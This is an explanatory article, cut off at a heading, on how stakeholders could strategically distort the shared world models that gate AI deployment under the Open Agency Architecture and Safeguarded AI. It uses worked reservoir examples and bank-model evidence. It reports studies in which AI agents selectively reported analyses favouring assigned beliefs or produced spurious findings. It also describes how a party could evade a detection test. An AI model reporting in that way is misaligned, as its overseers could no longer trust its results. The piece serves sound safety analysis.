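# Strategic distortion of jointly authored world models

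## What is a jointly authored world model, and who contributes to it?

A world model is a formal description of how the world behaves, which people and machines use to predict the effects of a course of action. Weather services have one for the atmosphere, and grid operators have one for the grid. A jointly authored world model is one that several parties write together. Some AI safety researchers want to make such models central to how societies approve powerful AI systems. The parties that a system will affect would first agree on a model, and nobody would switch the system on until a computer had checked a proof that its behaviour is safe according to that model.

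The party that knows most about some part of the world often has a stake in the answer. A hydropower company, for example, knows its river better than any regulator does, but it also earns more if everyone believes that floods are small. Such a party, called a contributor here, can supply a submodel covering a single domain such as river inflow or power demand, particular numbers inside a submodel, or a whole rival account of how the world works. Strategic distortion means choosing a contribution for its effect on the final decision rather than for its accuracy.

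### The Open Agency Architecture

In 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, proposed a scheme of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without the system itself causing a catastrophe. He called the design an open agency because it splits the work among many AI services and many people, which makes the whole more like an international agency than a single agent.

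An agenda-setting system first helps the human representatives agree on what is open to negotiation. AI modellers then use data and human ideas to draft the world model as a formal description, so the people's job is closer to code review than to modelling from scratch. Some of the modellers also look for sequences of events that the current draft allows but that would greatly surprise a human, since such a surprise may indicate a gap in the draft.

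Every edit goes into a version-control system, like the ones programmers use to track changes to shared code. It records which stakeholders have reviewed which piece, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. A town council without a hydrologist could therefore defer to someone it trusts on the part of the model that covers the river. A second group of AI services, the elicitors, help people express what they want in the same formal language. A separate version-control system tracks those wishes.

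Next, a planner searches for policies, which are rules for what the AI system does in each situation. It finds candidates by trial and error inside the model, under many weightings of the stakeholders' wishes. An adversarial verifier looks for the worst outcome the model allows under each candidate. Dalrymple lets AI heuristics speed up this search, but designs it so that they cannot make it accept a false result. A bargaining solver then works out how good each policy would be for each stakeholder, and picks one for which no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Finally, the stakeholders receive a report on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by something like a weighted majority vote.

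Building the world model is political as well as technical, because the planner, the verifier, the bargaining solver and whoever writes the report for the voters all work from the model. A stakeholder can therefore affect the outcome of the bargaining through the model, without intervening in the bargaining directly.

The planned model was enormous. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie liken it to a cross between Google Earth and two video games, with humans checking it line by line. Dalrymple thought it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. It is much less clear who the stakeholders would be. Kolly and Segerie mention countries, religions, companies and future people as candidates, and they count choosing the stakeholders and deciding how much weight each would get among the plan's main weaknesses.

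### Hypotheses, credal sets and certificates

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the formal terms. A river reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres, and an AI system will run the gates. Before each flood season, the system must leave some of the reservoir empty to catch the year's largest flood. A power company wants the reservoir full, because every million cubic metres of empty space costs it £200,000 a year. A town downstream wants plenty of empty space, and farmers want water for the summer. These three and a river agency write the world model together. The company owns the river gauges, so it supplies the submodel for inflow. The safety requirement limits the chance of an overflow to 1% in any year.

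A hypothesis is one complete candidate account of how the world behaves. Suppose there are two. On the mild hypothesis the year's largest flood averages 10 million cubic metres, and on the severe one it averages 12 million. Both use an exponential distribution to keep the arithmetic short, so the chance that the flood exceeds the empty space s is e^(−s/m), where m is the average flood. Three policies then give the following results.

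| Space left empty (million m³) | Overflow chance, mild | Overflow chance, severe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.83% | 3.57% | 3.57% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 1.55% | 1.55% |
| 60 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

If the model contains only the mild hypothesis, the system has to leave 50 million cubic metres of space empty. If the model contains both hypotheses, the system has to leave 60 million, and the company loses another £2 million a year.

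The last column applies the worst-case rule, which judges each policy by the hypothesis under which it does worst. The hypothesis set is the collection of hypotheses under which a policy must be acceptable. An ordinary statistician would instead give each hypothesis a probability and average the results. Somebody who puts 80% on the mild hypothesis gets an overflow chance of about 0.85% for the middle policy, and would approve it. The worst-case rule doesn't use such probabilities, which makes it appealing when nobody has a good basis for them, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a market crash that no one can assign a probability to but that a sensible analysis has to allow for.

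A new hypothesis can therefore remove policies from the approved list but never add one. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves the same for a related kind of safeguard that must hold in every world on a supplied list. The power to remove policies might tempt a contributor who has a pessimistic hypothesis, though whether it amounts to a veto needs longer discussion.

A credal set is a convex hypothesis set, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For the reservoir, that is every weighting from all mild to all severe. Including the mixtures is mathematically convenient and doesn't change the worst case, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The middle policy's worst figure stays at 1.55%. In a footnote to the 2022 post, Dalrymple remarks that people have rediscovered credal sets many times under different names, and that he mostly means credal sets when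 he writes "infra-Bayesian", a term from the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. In this sense, an infra-Bayesian world model is a large family of ordinary probabilistic models, because for each situation it gives a credal set of distributions over next states instead of a single distribution.

The hope is that the family of models will be wide enough to include one close to reality, yet narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. A reader who summarised the plan in the comments under davidad's post thought it depended heavily on that hope, and asked for a toy example. The theory is also hard to learn. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood her series of articles on it. Experts who cannot read the framework will have a hard time checking what other contributors have written in it.

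The last component is the certificate, a checkable proof that a policy meets a safety requirement, given the world model. For the reservoir, it would be a proof that the chance of overflow is at most 1% under every hypothesis in the set. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme that grew out of the 2022 post, borrows the idea from computer science, where an algorithm outputs its answer with enough extra information for a second, very simple program to confirm it. The search for the answer can be completely opaque because only the checker has to be trustworthy, and the checker can be short enough for people to verify by hand.

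A certificate that every party can check is attractive when the parties do not trust one another. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare it with nuclear treaties, several of which countries could ratify largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. The comparison holds for the proof but not for the model, because a certificate is only as good as the model it refers to. Suppose the river is the severe one and the model contains only the mild hypothesis. The certificate for 50 million cubic metres then contains no errors and every party can check it, but the reservoir has a 1.55% chance of overflowing each year, about one and a half times what the rule permits.

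Dalrymple calls the models the "root of trust" for certification and wants teams of humans to audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a way to discount a certificate for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof over n steps should meet its requirement with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For a reservoir with one decision a day and an ε of one in a thousand, that gives about 69% over a year. Someone has to supply ε, however. An engineer can perhaps estimate how often a model built in good faith is wrong, but a contributor who chooses the errors deliberately is unlikely to report their frequency.

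### One merged model, or one for each party

The 2022 post describes a single model that all the stakeholders review. Yet in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which he wrote, Dalrymple says that the architecture would elicit "even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders" and then bargain over the policies. If each party keeps its own model, the power company and the town each judge every policy by their own flood forecast, and the bargaining solver searches for a policy acceptable to both. A company that skews its forecast then mostly changes the account of its own gains and losses, which is close to misstating its preferences.

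In a merged model, all the parties sign one document, so the company's inflow figures also determine what the town can expect and whether the gates get their certificate. Strategic distortion is mainly a problem in merged models, because one party's contribution affects everyone else's predictions.

The line between a merged model and separate ones is not sharp. Parties who cannot agree about floods might put both accounts into the hypothesis set, which would make the merged model partly a collection of separate ones. A version-control system that tracks where stakeholders agree to disagree seems to allow this. Dalrymple does not say what happens to a disagreement after it is recorded.

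### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, where he became director of a £59 million programme. His 2024 programme thesis describes a "gatekeeper", which combines a world model, a safety specification and a proof checker, and lets an AI system operate only if the proof is valid. The idea's scope had shrunk from a model of more or less everything to a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain.

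The thesis is also more specific about who contributes what. In its diagram of the workflow, edits to the model come from scientists and "trusted expert user groups", published papers and data. Collective deliberation feeds into the safety specification instead, and humans review all edits to both. Having experts supply the facts and the wider public supply the values is reasonable as long as the experts have nothing to gain, but in fields like these they often work for the firms concerned. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 professionals in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. There is no sign that anybody misled the team, but the people who could explain the industry to it worked in that industry.

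ARIA later changed this plan. Dalrymple explained in an interview on 28 November 2025 (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*) that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team to train AI for the gatekeeper workflow seemed much less worthwhile, since the abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and turns the programme towards making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, and by November 2026 it was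 putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

The full multi-party scheme therefore remains a design, but Ammann still wants parts of it, such as tools that draw out assumptions and requirements when the knowledge is spread across several parties. Her list of possible applications includes energy dispatch, epidemiology and water operations. She also observes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Once proofs are easy to produce, a party that wants a different result has little reason to attack the proof.

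The programme has done a fair amount of work on preferences. The 2024 thesis includes plans for groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, for bargaining methods to reconcile their views, and for a joint decision on each deployment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals offered £3.4 million for research on such questions, including how to bargain when goals, risk tolerances and preferences are irreconcilable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the winners lists six teams, including one led by Markus Brill, who works on combining people's conflicting views about safety. Ammann keeps all this in version 2.0. She adds that information about preferences may be partial or uncertain, and points to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that still work when participants pursue their own interests.

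None of these programme documents discusses a contributor who deliberately distorts the world model. The 2024 call invites researchers to "red-team" governance structures, meaning to attack them to find weak spots, but those structures belong to the organisation that was going to do the machine learning. The 2022 post and its comments discuss collusion, but between AI systems. The closest passage is a footnote in the 2024 thesis, where Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that both these and its overall structure "can encode bias in hard-to-notice ways". He was thinking of subjects like crime, where the data reflect old prejudices, not of a power company with a river gauge. But an auditor would face much the same task in either case, with every number visible and no obvious reason to question any of them.

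## How can a contributor steer the certified policy?

Suppose the AI system at the reservoir has only three policies: keep the water high, medium or low. High water earns the power company £10 million a year, medium water £7 million and low water £4 million. Each year, there is a probability q of an extreme inflow, which floods the town with a probability of 0.5 if the water is high, 0.2 if it is medium and 0.05 if it is low. The yearly flood risk is q times the probability for the chosen water level. The planner chooses the policy that earns the most among those with a yearly flood risk of at most 1%.

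| q in the world model | Risk, high water | Risk, medium water | Risk, low water | Certified policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (power company's figure) | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | High |
| 4% (honest figure) | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | Medium |
| 10% (town's figure) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | Low |
| 25% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 1.25% | None |

With the honest figure of 4%, the planner certifies the medium water level. If the other parties accept a figure of 2% from the power company, the high level just passes and the company earns another £3 million a year. The town's real flood risk is then 2%, twice the limit. If everyone accepts 10% from the town, the planner certifies the low level. Compared with the medium level, the company loses £3 million a year and the town's real risk falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, a reduction also worth £3 million a year if a flood would cost the town £500 million. If everyone accepts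 25%, no level passes and the AI system stays off, which helps the town only if the people who then work the gates by hand are more cautious than the system would have been.

Both parties can do this arithmetic in advance because they know the planner's rule. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the energy company Enron as a real example. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation method, so an owner of power plants or lines can time its maintenance to move prices in its favour. Enron did this legally. A scheme that relies on every party checking the result can hardly keep its planner secret.

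### Parameter values and the shape of a submodel

The simplest distortion is to misstate a parameter value, as when the company writes 2% where its own engineers believe 4%. A long enough inflow record would rule out some false figures, but many rivers have short records. Hu et al. (2020) tested flood estimates for six regions of the United States against reference values from 70 years of data. The uncertainty about the 100-year flood (the one with a 1% chance each year) was about 50% larger with a 35-year record and about 100% larger with a 20-year record.

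Whether a contributor would want to push a number up or down depends on what the number is for. In the dispute over India's Baglihar dam, on a river whose use is governed by a treaty with Pakistan, India put the largest flood the dam should withstand at 16,500 cubic metres per second and Pakistan put it at 14,900, according to Kashmir Life's *The Overseas Battle*. India wanted a spillway with gates, and the Indian Embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* records Pakistan's objection that the site didn't need one. The larger flood presumably made the gates easier to justify, although the side building a dam might be expected to prefer a smaller one.

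A contributor can also leave every parameter at its best-fitting value and choose the structure of the submodel instead. Suppose the data establish that a flood half the size of an extreme inflow comes one year in ten. Two curves can both fit that figure and still give different chances of an extreme inflow. An exponential curve squares the chance when the size doubles, so q is 1% and high water easily passes certification. A curve with a heavier tail might multiply the chance by only 0.4, so q is 4% and the planner certifies medium.

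Engineers face this choice at the Pueblo Dam in Colorado. The US Bureau of Reclamation allows its dams an average of one death per 1,000 years, and a failure at Pueblo could kill up to 376 people, so analysts check whether water would go over the top less than once in about 400,000 years. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) compares three single distributions with three that mix two kinds of flood, using 81 years of gauge readings, three older floods and one limit from geological evidence. Extrapolating from these data to 400,000 years gives results that depend heavily on which curve is fitted. A mixed distribution fitted best, and allowing for the mixture raised the assessed risk of overtopping. A contributor who submitted the log-Pearson III, one of the single distributions, would still be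 following the US government's standard.

### Omissions, resolution and boundaries

The mixture at Pueblo comes from two causes of flooding, summer snowmelt and summer rainstorms, and storms usually cause the largest floods. A contributor can also lower q by leaving out one of these causes. Suppose storms and snowmelt each have an independent 2% chance per year of bringing an extreme inflow to the reservoir. Then q is 3.96%. A submodel that covers only storms gives 2%, which is correct for storms, and the planner certifies high.

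The town can also steer the policy by leaving things out. If good weather forecasts let the operators release water before a storm, the chance of a flood at high water might be 0.25 instead of 0.5. High water would then pass even with the honest q of 4%, so the town has a reason to supply a submodel without forecasts.

Manheim describes failures in which a model lacks a factor that becomes dominant once somebody optimises the system, as the planner does here. For example, if a reservoir has always been kept at a medium level, its records would not show that a gate jams under the pressure of high water. A company that knew about the fault could leave it out of the model, and years of past operation would still seem to support the model.

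A contributor can change the policy by changing the model's resolution, without leaving out or falsifying anything. Suppose one year in four is wet, with a q of 10%, and the other years are dry, with a q of 2%. The average is 4%, so under a model with a single figure, the certified policy is medium every year. If the winter snowpack reveals which kind of year is coming, a finer model changes the certified policy to high in dry years and low in wet ones. The company then earns £8.5 million a year on average instead of £7 million, and the average flood risk rises slightly, from 0.8% to 0.875%. Both models are accurate, so the company can give respectable scientific reasons for preferring the finer one, as can the town for preferring the simpler one, and each will argue for its preference.

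The model's boundary matters in a similar way. With a q of 4%, high water has a flood risk of 2%. If half the floods would hit the east bank and half the west bank, a separate model for each bank shows a risk of 1%, and high water passes in both. Developers similarly split projects to avoid environmental assessments. Enríquez de Salamanca, in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, concludes from law and practice, mainly in Spain, that this is much more common than people generally accept.

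### Hypotheses and duplicates

When a certificate has to cover every hypothesis in a set, the town only needs to get a hypothesis with q = 10% into the set, without persuading anyone that it is true. How hard that is depends on how much supporting data the rules require. Adding milder hypotheses won't help the company, but it can withhold a severe one that only it knows about.

A contributor can also steer the policy by withholding evidence. Suppose the company commissions three competent studies of the river, which put q at 2%, 4% and 6%, and submits only the lowest. Manheim calls this input filtering, as opposed to input spoofing, where a party makes up evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, a 2018 simulation study, modelled a propagandist who never invents results or interferes with the scientists. In each round, the propagandist passes on to policy makers only the scientists'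 results that favour one theory. The policy makers also hear from some scientists directly, so they may count the same favourable result twice.

A contributor can arrange such double counting on purpose if the planner averages the submodels it receives. Suppose the river agency submits a q of 4% and the company submits 1%, so the average is 2.5% and the planner certifies medium. The company then submits a second submodel, built with different software, that gives 0.9%. The average drops just below 2% and high water passes. If the company submits the copy through a consultancy, this is what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. Duplicates have no effect under the worst-case rule, which would still use the agency's 4%.

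*Gaia Network*, a proposal for a shared web of world models that builds on the Open Agency Architecture, acknowledges that conspiracies could give bad models high weights. It argues that they only add noise, because users can go back through the network's history and mark down whatever turned out to be poor. That is plausible for a model that makes a testable prediction every day. But an extreme inflow with a yearly chance of 4% comes once in 25 years on average, so the company's duplicates could affect the gates for decades before anyone had evidence to mark them down.

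### Assumptions where two submodels meet

The certificates Dalrymple wants in the 2024 thesis are conditional. They would prove that if a precondition holds for part of the system at one time, the probability of some later result lies within a stated range. In the reservoir, the figure of 0.2 depends on the water actually being at medium when the extreme inflow arrives.

Suppose that half of all extreme inflows come a few days after another storm, which has already raised the water by one level. At medium, the chance of a flood during an extreme inflow is then the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35, so the yearly risk is 1.4% and medium fails. Low passes with a yearly risk of 0.5%, so a correct model would certify low. Yet the submodels correctly describe how often extreme inflows occur and what happens to the dam at each level. If the company notices the gap between the submodels, it gains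 £3 million a year by not reporting it.

A strict proof checker would require someone to establish the precondition, but it could not detect that "water level" means the level at the start of the season in one submodel and when the storm arrives in the other. The Pueblo analysis has a similar connection between its parts. Analysts take a peak flow from the flood statistics, scale a typical flood's curve of flow over time to that peak, and feed the result into a program that simulates the dam. Overtopping depends on the volume of water as well as the peak, so whoever picks the typical flood can affect the answer without changing the statistics.

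Checklists help only with assumptions that someone thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues compared 1,120 choices made by AI data analysts with a fixed list of the usual ones. About a third of the choices were not on the list, and in at least one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

### When distortion pays

A contributor can expect to profit from distortion when p × G > d × C, where G is the gain from the changed policy, p is the chance that the contribution changes the policy, d is the chance of being caught and C is the cost of being caught. Suppose high water is worth an extra £30 million to the company over the certificate's ten-year life, and the company thinks its 2% figure has an even chance of being accepted. The expected gain is £15 million. If exposure would cost £40 million in fines and lost business, the company can expect to profit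 as long as the chance of exposure is below 37.5%.

G has to include the contributor's share of any harm. Moving from medium to high adds 1.2 percentage points to the real flood risk, which costs a town with £500 million at stake an average of £6 million a year. If the company were liable for all that damage, it would lose £3 million a year overall by distorting q. The company is tempted to distort q because most of the loss falls on other people.

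*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) makes the same comparison for travellers who might misstate their preferences under a scheme that rewards sustainable transport. In a simulation based on observed travel choices, travellers lost more than they gained from manipulation when the scheme collected preferences in a realistic way. The paper recommends launching such a scheme only if manipulation brings no advantage over the relevant period. The reservoir's designers could run a similar test, but they would have to guess the company's own estimate of its chance of getting caught.

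Most changes to q don't affect the certified policy. Every value above 2% and up to 5% leads to medium, so a company that reported 3% instead of an honest 4% would risk exposure for no benefit. But if the honest value were 2.1%, reporting 2% would bring in the full £3 million a year, and an auditor would be very unlikely to notice.

Threshold analysis finds such points systematically. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) uses it to find the smallest change in a medical study's result that would alter which treatment comes out best. The method divides the best treatment's lead over a rival by how much that lead changes per unit change in the result. The same division works for the reservoir. At a q of 4%, the risk from high water exceeds the limit by 1 percentage point, and each point of q adds half a point to that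 risk, so q has to fall by 2 points to permit high water. The risk from medium water is 0.2 points below the limit, and each point of q adds 0.2, so a rise of slightly more than 1 point rules it out. The other parameters have thresholds too.

| Parameter | Honest value | Value that gets high certified | Value that rules out medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4% | 2% or less | More than 5% |
| Flood chance at high water | 0.5 | 0.25 or less | No effect |
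| Flood chance at medium water | 0.2 | No effect | More than 0.25 |
| Flood chance at low water | 0.05 | No effect | No effect |

The flood chance at low water could double without changing the policy, so nobody has much reason to distort it. Phillippo and colleagues similarly argue that a medical study with a high risk of bias is of little concern if it barely influences the recommendation. Auditors could use the analysis to decide what to check, but a contributor could also use it to decide what to distort. A contributor can also combine small changes. If the company reports a q of 3% and a flood chance of 0.33 at high water, neither change would be enough alone, but together they give a risk of 0.99%. Phillippo and colleagues extend their method to several changes at once, which an audit of a large world model would need.

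### Lying, selection and honest disagreement

A company that believes q is 4% and reports 2% is lying. A company that fits ten defensible models, gets answers between 2% and 6%, and submits the lowest because it likes the resulting policy is selecting. Everything in its submission may be true, but it leaves out the other nine models. A company whose hydrologists sincerely think q is 2% disagrees with the agency. Only lying and selection are strategic distortion, yet in all three cases the company could submit the same file, with the same data, code and estimate of 2%.

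A large gap between the parties' figures is weak evidence that either is lying. At Baglihar, according to the newspaper Dawn, India's design had 37.50 million cubic metres of working storage, Pakistan argued for 6.22 million, and the neutral expert allowed 32.56 million. Each side's figure suited its own interests, as it would if they were lying or if their engineers had honestly read the treaty differently.

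Even researchers with no money at stake can get very different answers from the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes an experiment in which 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams submitted an average of 17.5 models each, and the estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers disagree about whether the teams' politics affected their choices. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) found that teams in favour of immigration got more positive estimates than teams against it, and that five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) object that a coding error effectively dropped 80 data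 points from four teams, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once they correct it. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. Either way, the results vary so widely that an estimate near one end of the range isn't suspicious in itself.

Researchers can use AI agents to observe selection as it happens. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, including the one about immigration, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The opposing groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the agents explored, and the models they chose to report leaned further towards their assigned beliefs. On the immigration question,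 the groups reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

Reviewers could do little to stop this steering. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts found none in 78% of a smaller sample. The pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. The reviewers worked from summaries about as detailed as a published paper, so a reviewer with access to the full world model might do better. But a sincere researcher could have defended many of the choices. When two agents saw much the same negative association, one took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other suspected differences between countries and added controls. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, a power company could search through a hundred inflow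 models for $168.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents were told to pick, from defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The instruction changed their verdicts more than their estimates. For instance, one agent treated support from either of two measures as enough to support the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1. Loosening the criterion in this way would do little at the reservoir, where a proof checker applies a fixed safety limit, so a contributor there has to change the estimate itself.

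Selection that isn't visible in a submission can sometimes be detected in the process that produced it. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas tests fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. The researchers then reset an agent and ran it again on many subsamples to see whether it chose the same analysis more often when the result looked favourable. In one application to real data, an agent that had explicitly tried to restrain its search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

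This test requires access to the agent and assumes that whoever wrote the instructions did not adapt them to the data. A power company could evade it by searching privately with one agent, then giving a second agent instructions that lead straight to the model the company has already picked. The second agent would pass because it would choose that model whether or not the result looked favourable.

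## Do parties distort models when decisions depend on them?

Nobody has yet used a jointly authored world model to certify an AI policy, so there is no record of how contributors behave when they write one. But banks and developers of forest carbon projects have supplied models to decision makers for years, with large sums at stake, and researchers have compared many of those models with what happened later. Regulators and negotiators face similar problems with drug cost models, national emission plans and network companies' cost forecasts, and have their own ways of handling them. Experiments with research teams and AI agents are further from real decisions, but they show what happens when analysts with different views or instructions work on the same data.

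A wrong model is weak evidence of distortion, since honest modellers are often wrong too. The more convincing studies look for errors that grow when the party supplying the model has more to gain from them.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money, so banks usually prefer to hold less of it. The first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement, sorted loans into a few broad categories with fixed capital requirements. Its successor, Basel II, allowed banks to use their own models instead.

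A bank with its own model estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year, the share of the loan it would lose in a default, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. A public formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement. For a £100 million loan to a large company, due in two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the bank needs about £9.2 million of capital if it estimates the probability of default at 2%, £7.4 million at 1%, and £5.6 million at 0.5%. The requirement is also proportional to the share lost in a default, so halving that estimate halves the requirement. The power company at the reservoir is in much the same position, because it supplies q and knows exactly what the planner will do with it.

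German banks adopted this approach in stages from 2007, so for several years some loans were under the banks' own models while others were still under fixed requirements. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual German loans to study the change. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper put the banks' estimates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. On the £100 million loan, a shortfall of one point, from 2% to 1%, would save the bank £1.8 million of capital.

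Behn and colleagues reported in 2014 that loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often and lost more money. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that someone in the bank knew about risks missing from the figures for the regulator.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. The new approach took effect just before the financial crisis, so a model honestly fitted to calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But the crisis doesn't obviously explain why the models underpredicted defaults by more where banks had more to gain, or why banks charged more for the loans in question.

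Banks also model the risk on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The main figure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, studied how honestly banks report it. In the simplified form in their slides, the capital requirement is the reported value-at-risk times a multiplier, which depends on how often the bank's losses exceeded the reported figure in the past year. Under the Basel rules, the multiplier was 3 for a bank with up to four of these exceptions, rose to 3.4 at the fifth and reached 4 at the tenth.

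Suppose a bank's honest figure is £10 million, so it needs £30 million of capital. It reports £8 million instead, perhaps by fitting its model to a calmer period of past prices. If its daily results follow a normal curve, its losses will exceed the reported figure about eight times a year instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the requirement back to £30 million. Until the exceptions build up, the bank needs only £24 million. A bank that is short of capital might well underreport for that temporary reduction, even though it gains nothing in the long run.

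The results are consistent with this. Banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In their first draft, Begley and colleagues found three times as many after a fall of one standard deviation. Underreporting was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because they cause losses that reduce a bank's equity and also make its recent price data a poor guide to the next quarter. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. There is no particular reason to expect turbulence to change at the same point. The test supported the explanation that banks were trying to save capital.

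### Several banks, one loan

The German and trading studies had to judge banks' estimates against later events, which are partly a matter of luck. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing banks that lend to the same borrower. Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that lend jointly, and each member has to estimate the borrower's risk. If one member is consistently more optimistic than the others, safer customers can't explain the difference.

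Within these syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's usual optimism, so the same bank tended to become more optimistic as its capital fell. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In the 2014 version, Plosser and Santos found differences of up to one percentage point in the probability of default across whole portfolios.

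Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' estimates explained the interest rates on loans less well than other banks' estimates did, so they appear to contain less information. If low-capital banks knew something reassuring about the borrower that the others had missed, their estimates should have explained the rates at least as well.

Banks also disagree for reasons other than strategic distortion. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared the estimates that nine large US banks gave for the same syndicated loans. Estimates of default probability varied widely, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median. Banks differed much more consistently in their estimates of the loss in a default. For an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*,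 link such disagreement to differences between banks' credit models, to private information and to incentives. A regulator who punished every low estimate would therefore often punish honest disagreement.

The syndicate method could be useful for a jointly authored world model. If the river agency, the power company and an outside hydrologist each estimated q for several rivers, the company's figures might be lower than the others' mainly where it owns a dam. That pattern would be much better evidence of distortion than a low figure for one river, but the method requires several parties with enough data to estimate q.

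### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own model. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors behind the accords, agreed on an output floor of 72.5%. A bank adds up its assets, weighted by risk, once with its own models and once with a standard formula. If the standard formula gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to calculate its required capital from £72.5 billion.

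The floor does not stop a bank from shading its figure down from an honest £90 billion to £75 billion. It applies to the total, so a bank can still understate the risk of particular loans. It also hurts a bank whose portfolio is safe enough for £60 billion. That bank has an incentive to swap some of its safest loans for riskier ones that pay better, as long as the standard formula gives both the same weight.

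The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025, with increases scheduled to 55% for 2026 and the full 72.5% in 2030. Britain chose to start in January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law led regulators to make the largest banks calculate their capital both ways and meet the stricter result. On 19 March 2026, the US federal banking agencies proposed changes to capital requirements for banks of all sizes, according to lawyers at Simpson Thacher writing on Columbia Law School's blog.

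A floor at the reservoir would work in a similar way. Suppose hydrologists have a standard formula, based on nearby rivers, that gives a q of 5%. With a floor at 72.5% of that figure, nobody can enter a q below about 3.6%. The company can then no longer get high water certified by entering 2%, because even the lowest q allowed gives a flood risk of 1.8% a year, and the limit is 1%. If the river is unusually calm and the true q is 1.5%, the floor costs the company £3 million a year even if it reports q accurately. The floor also has no effect on the town's 10%. Bank regulators only worry about understatement, but a reservoir where one party wants a low q and another wants a high one would need a ceiling as well, and someone would have to write the standard formula.

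### Forest carbon baselines

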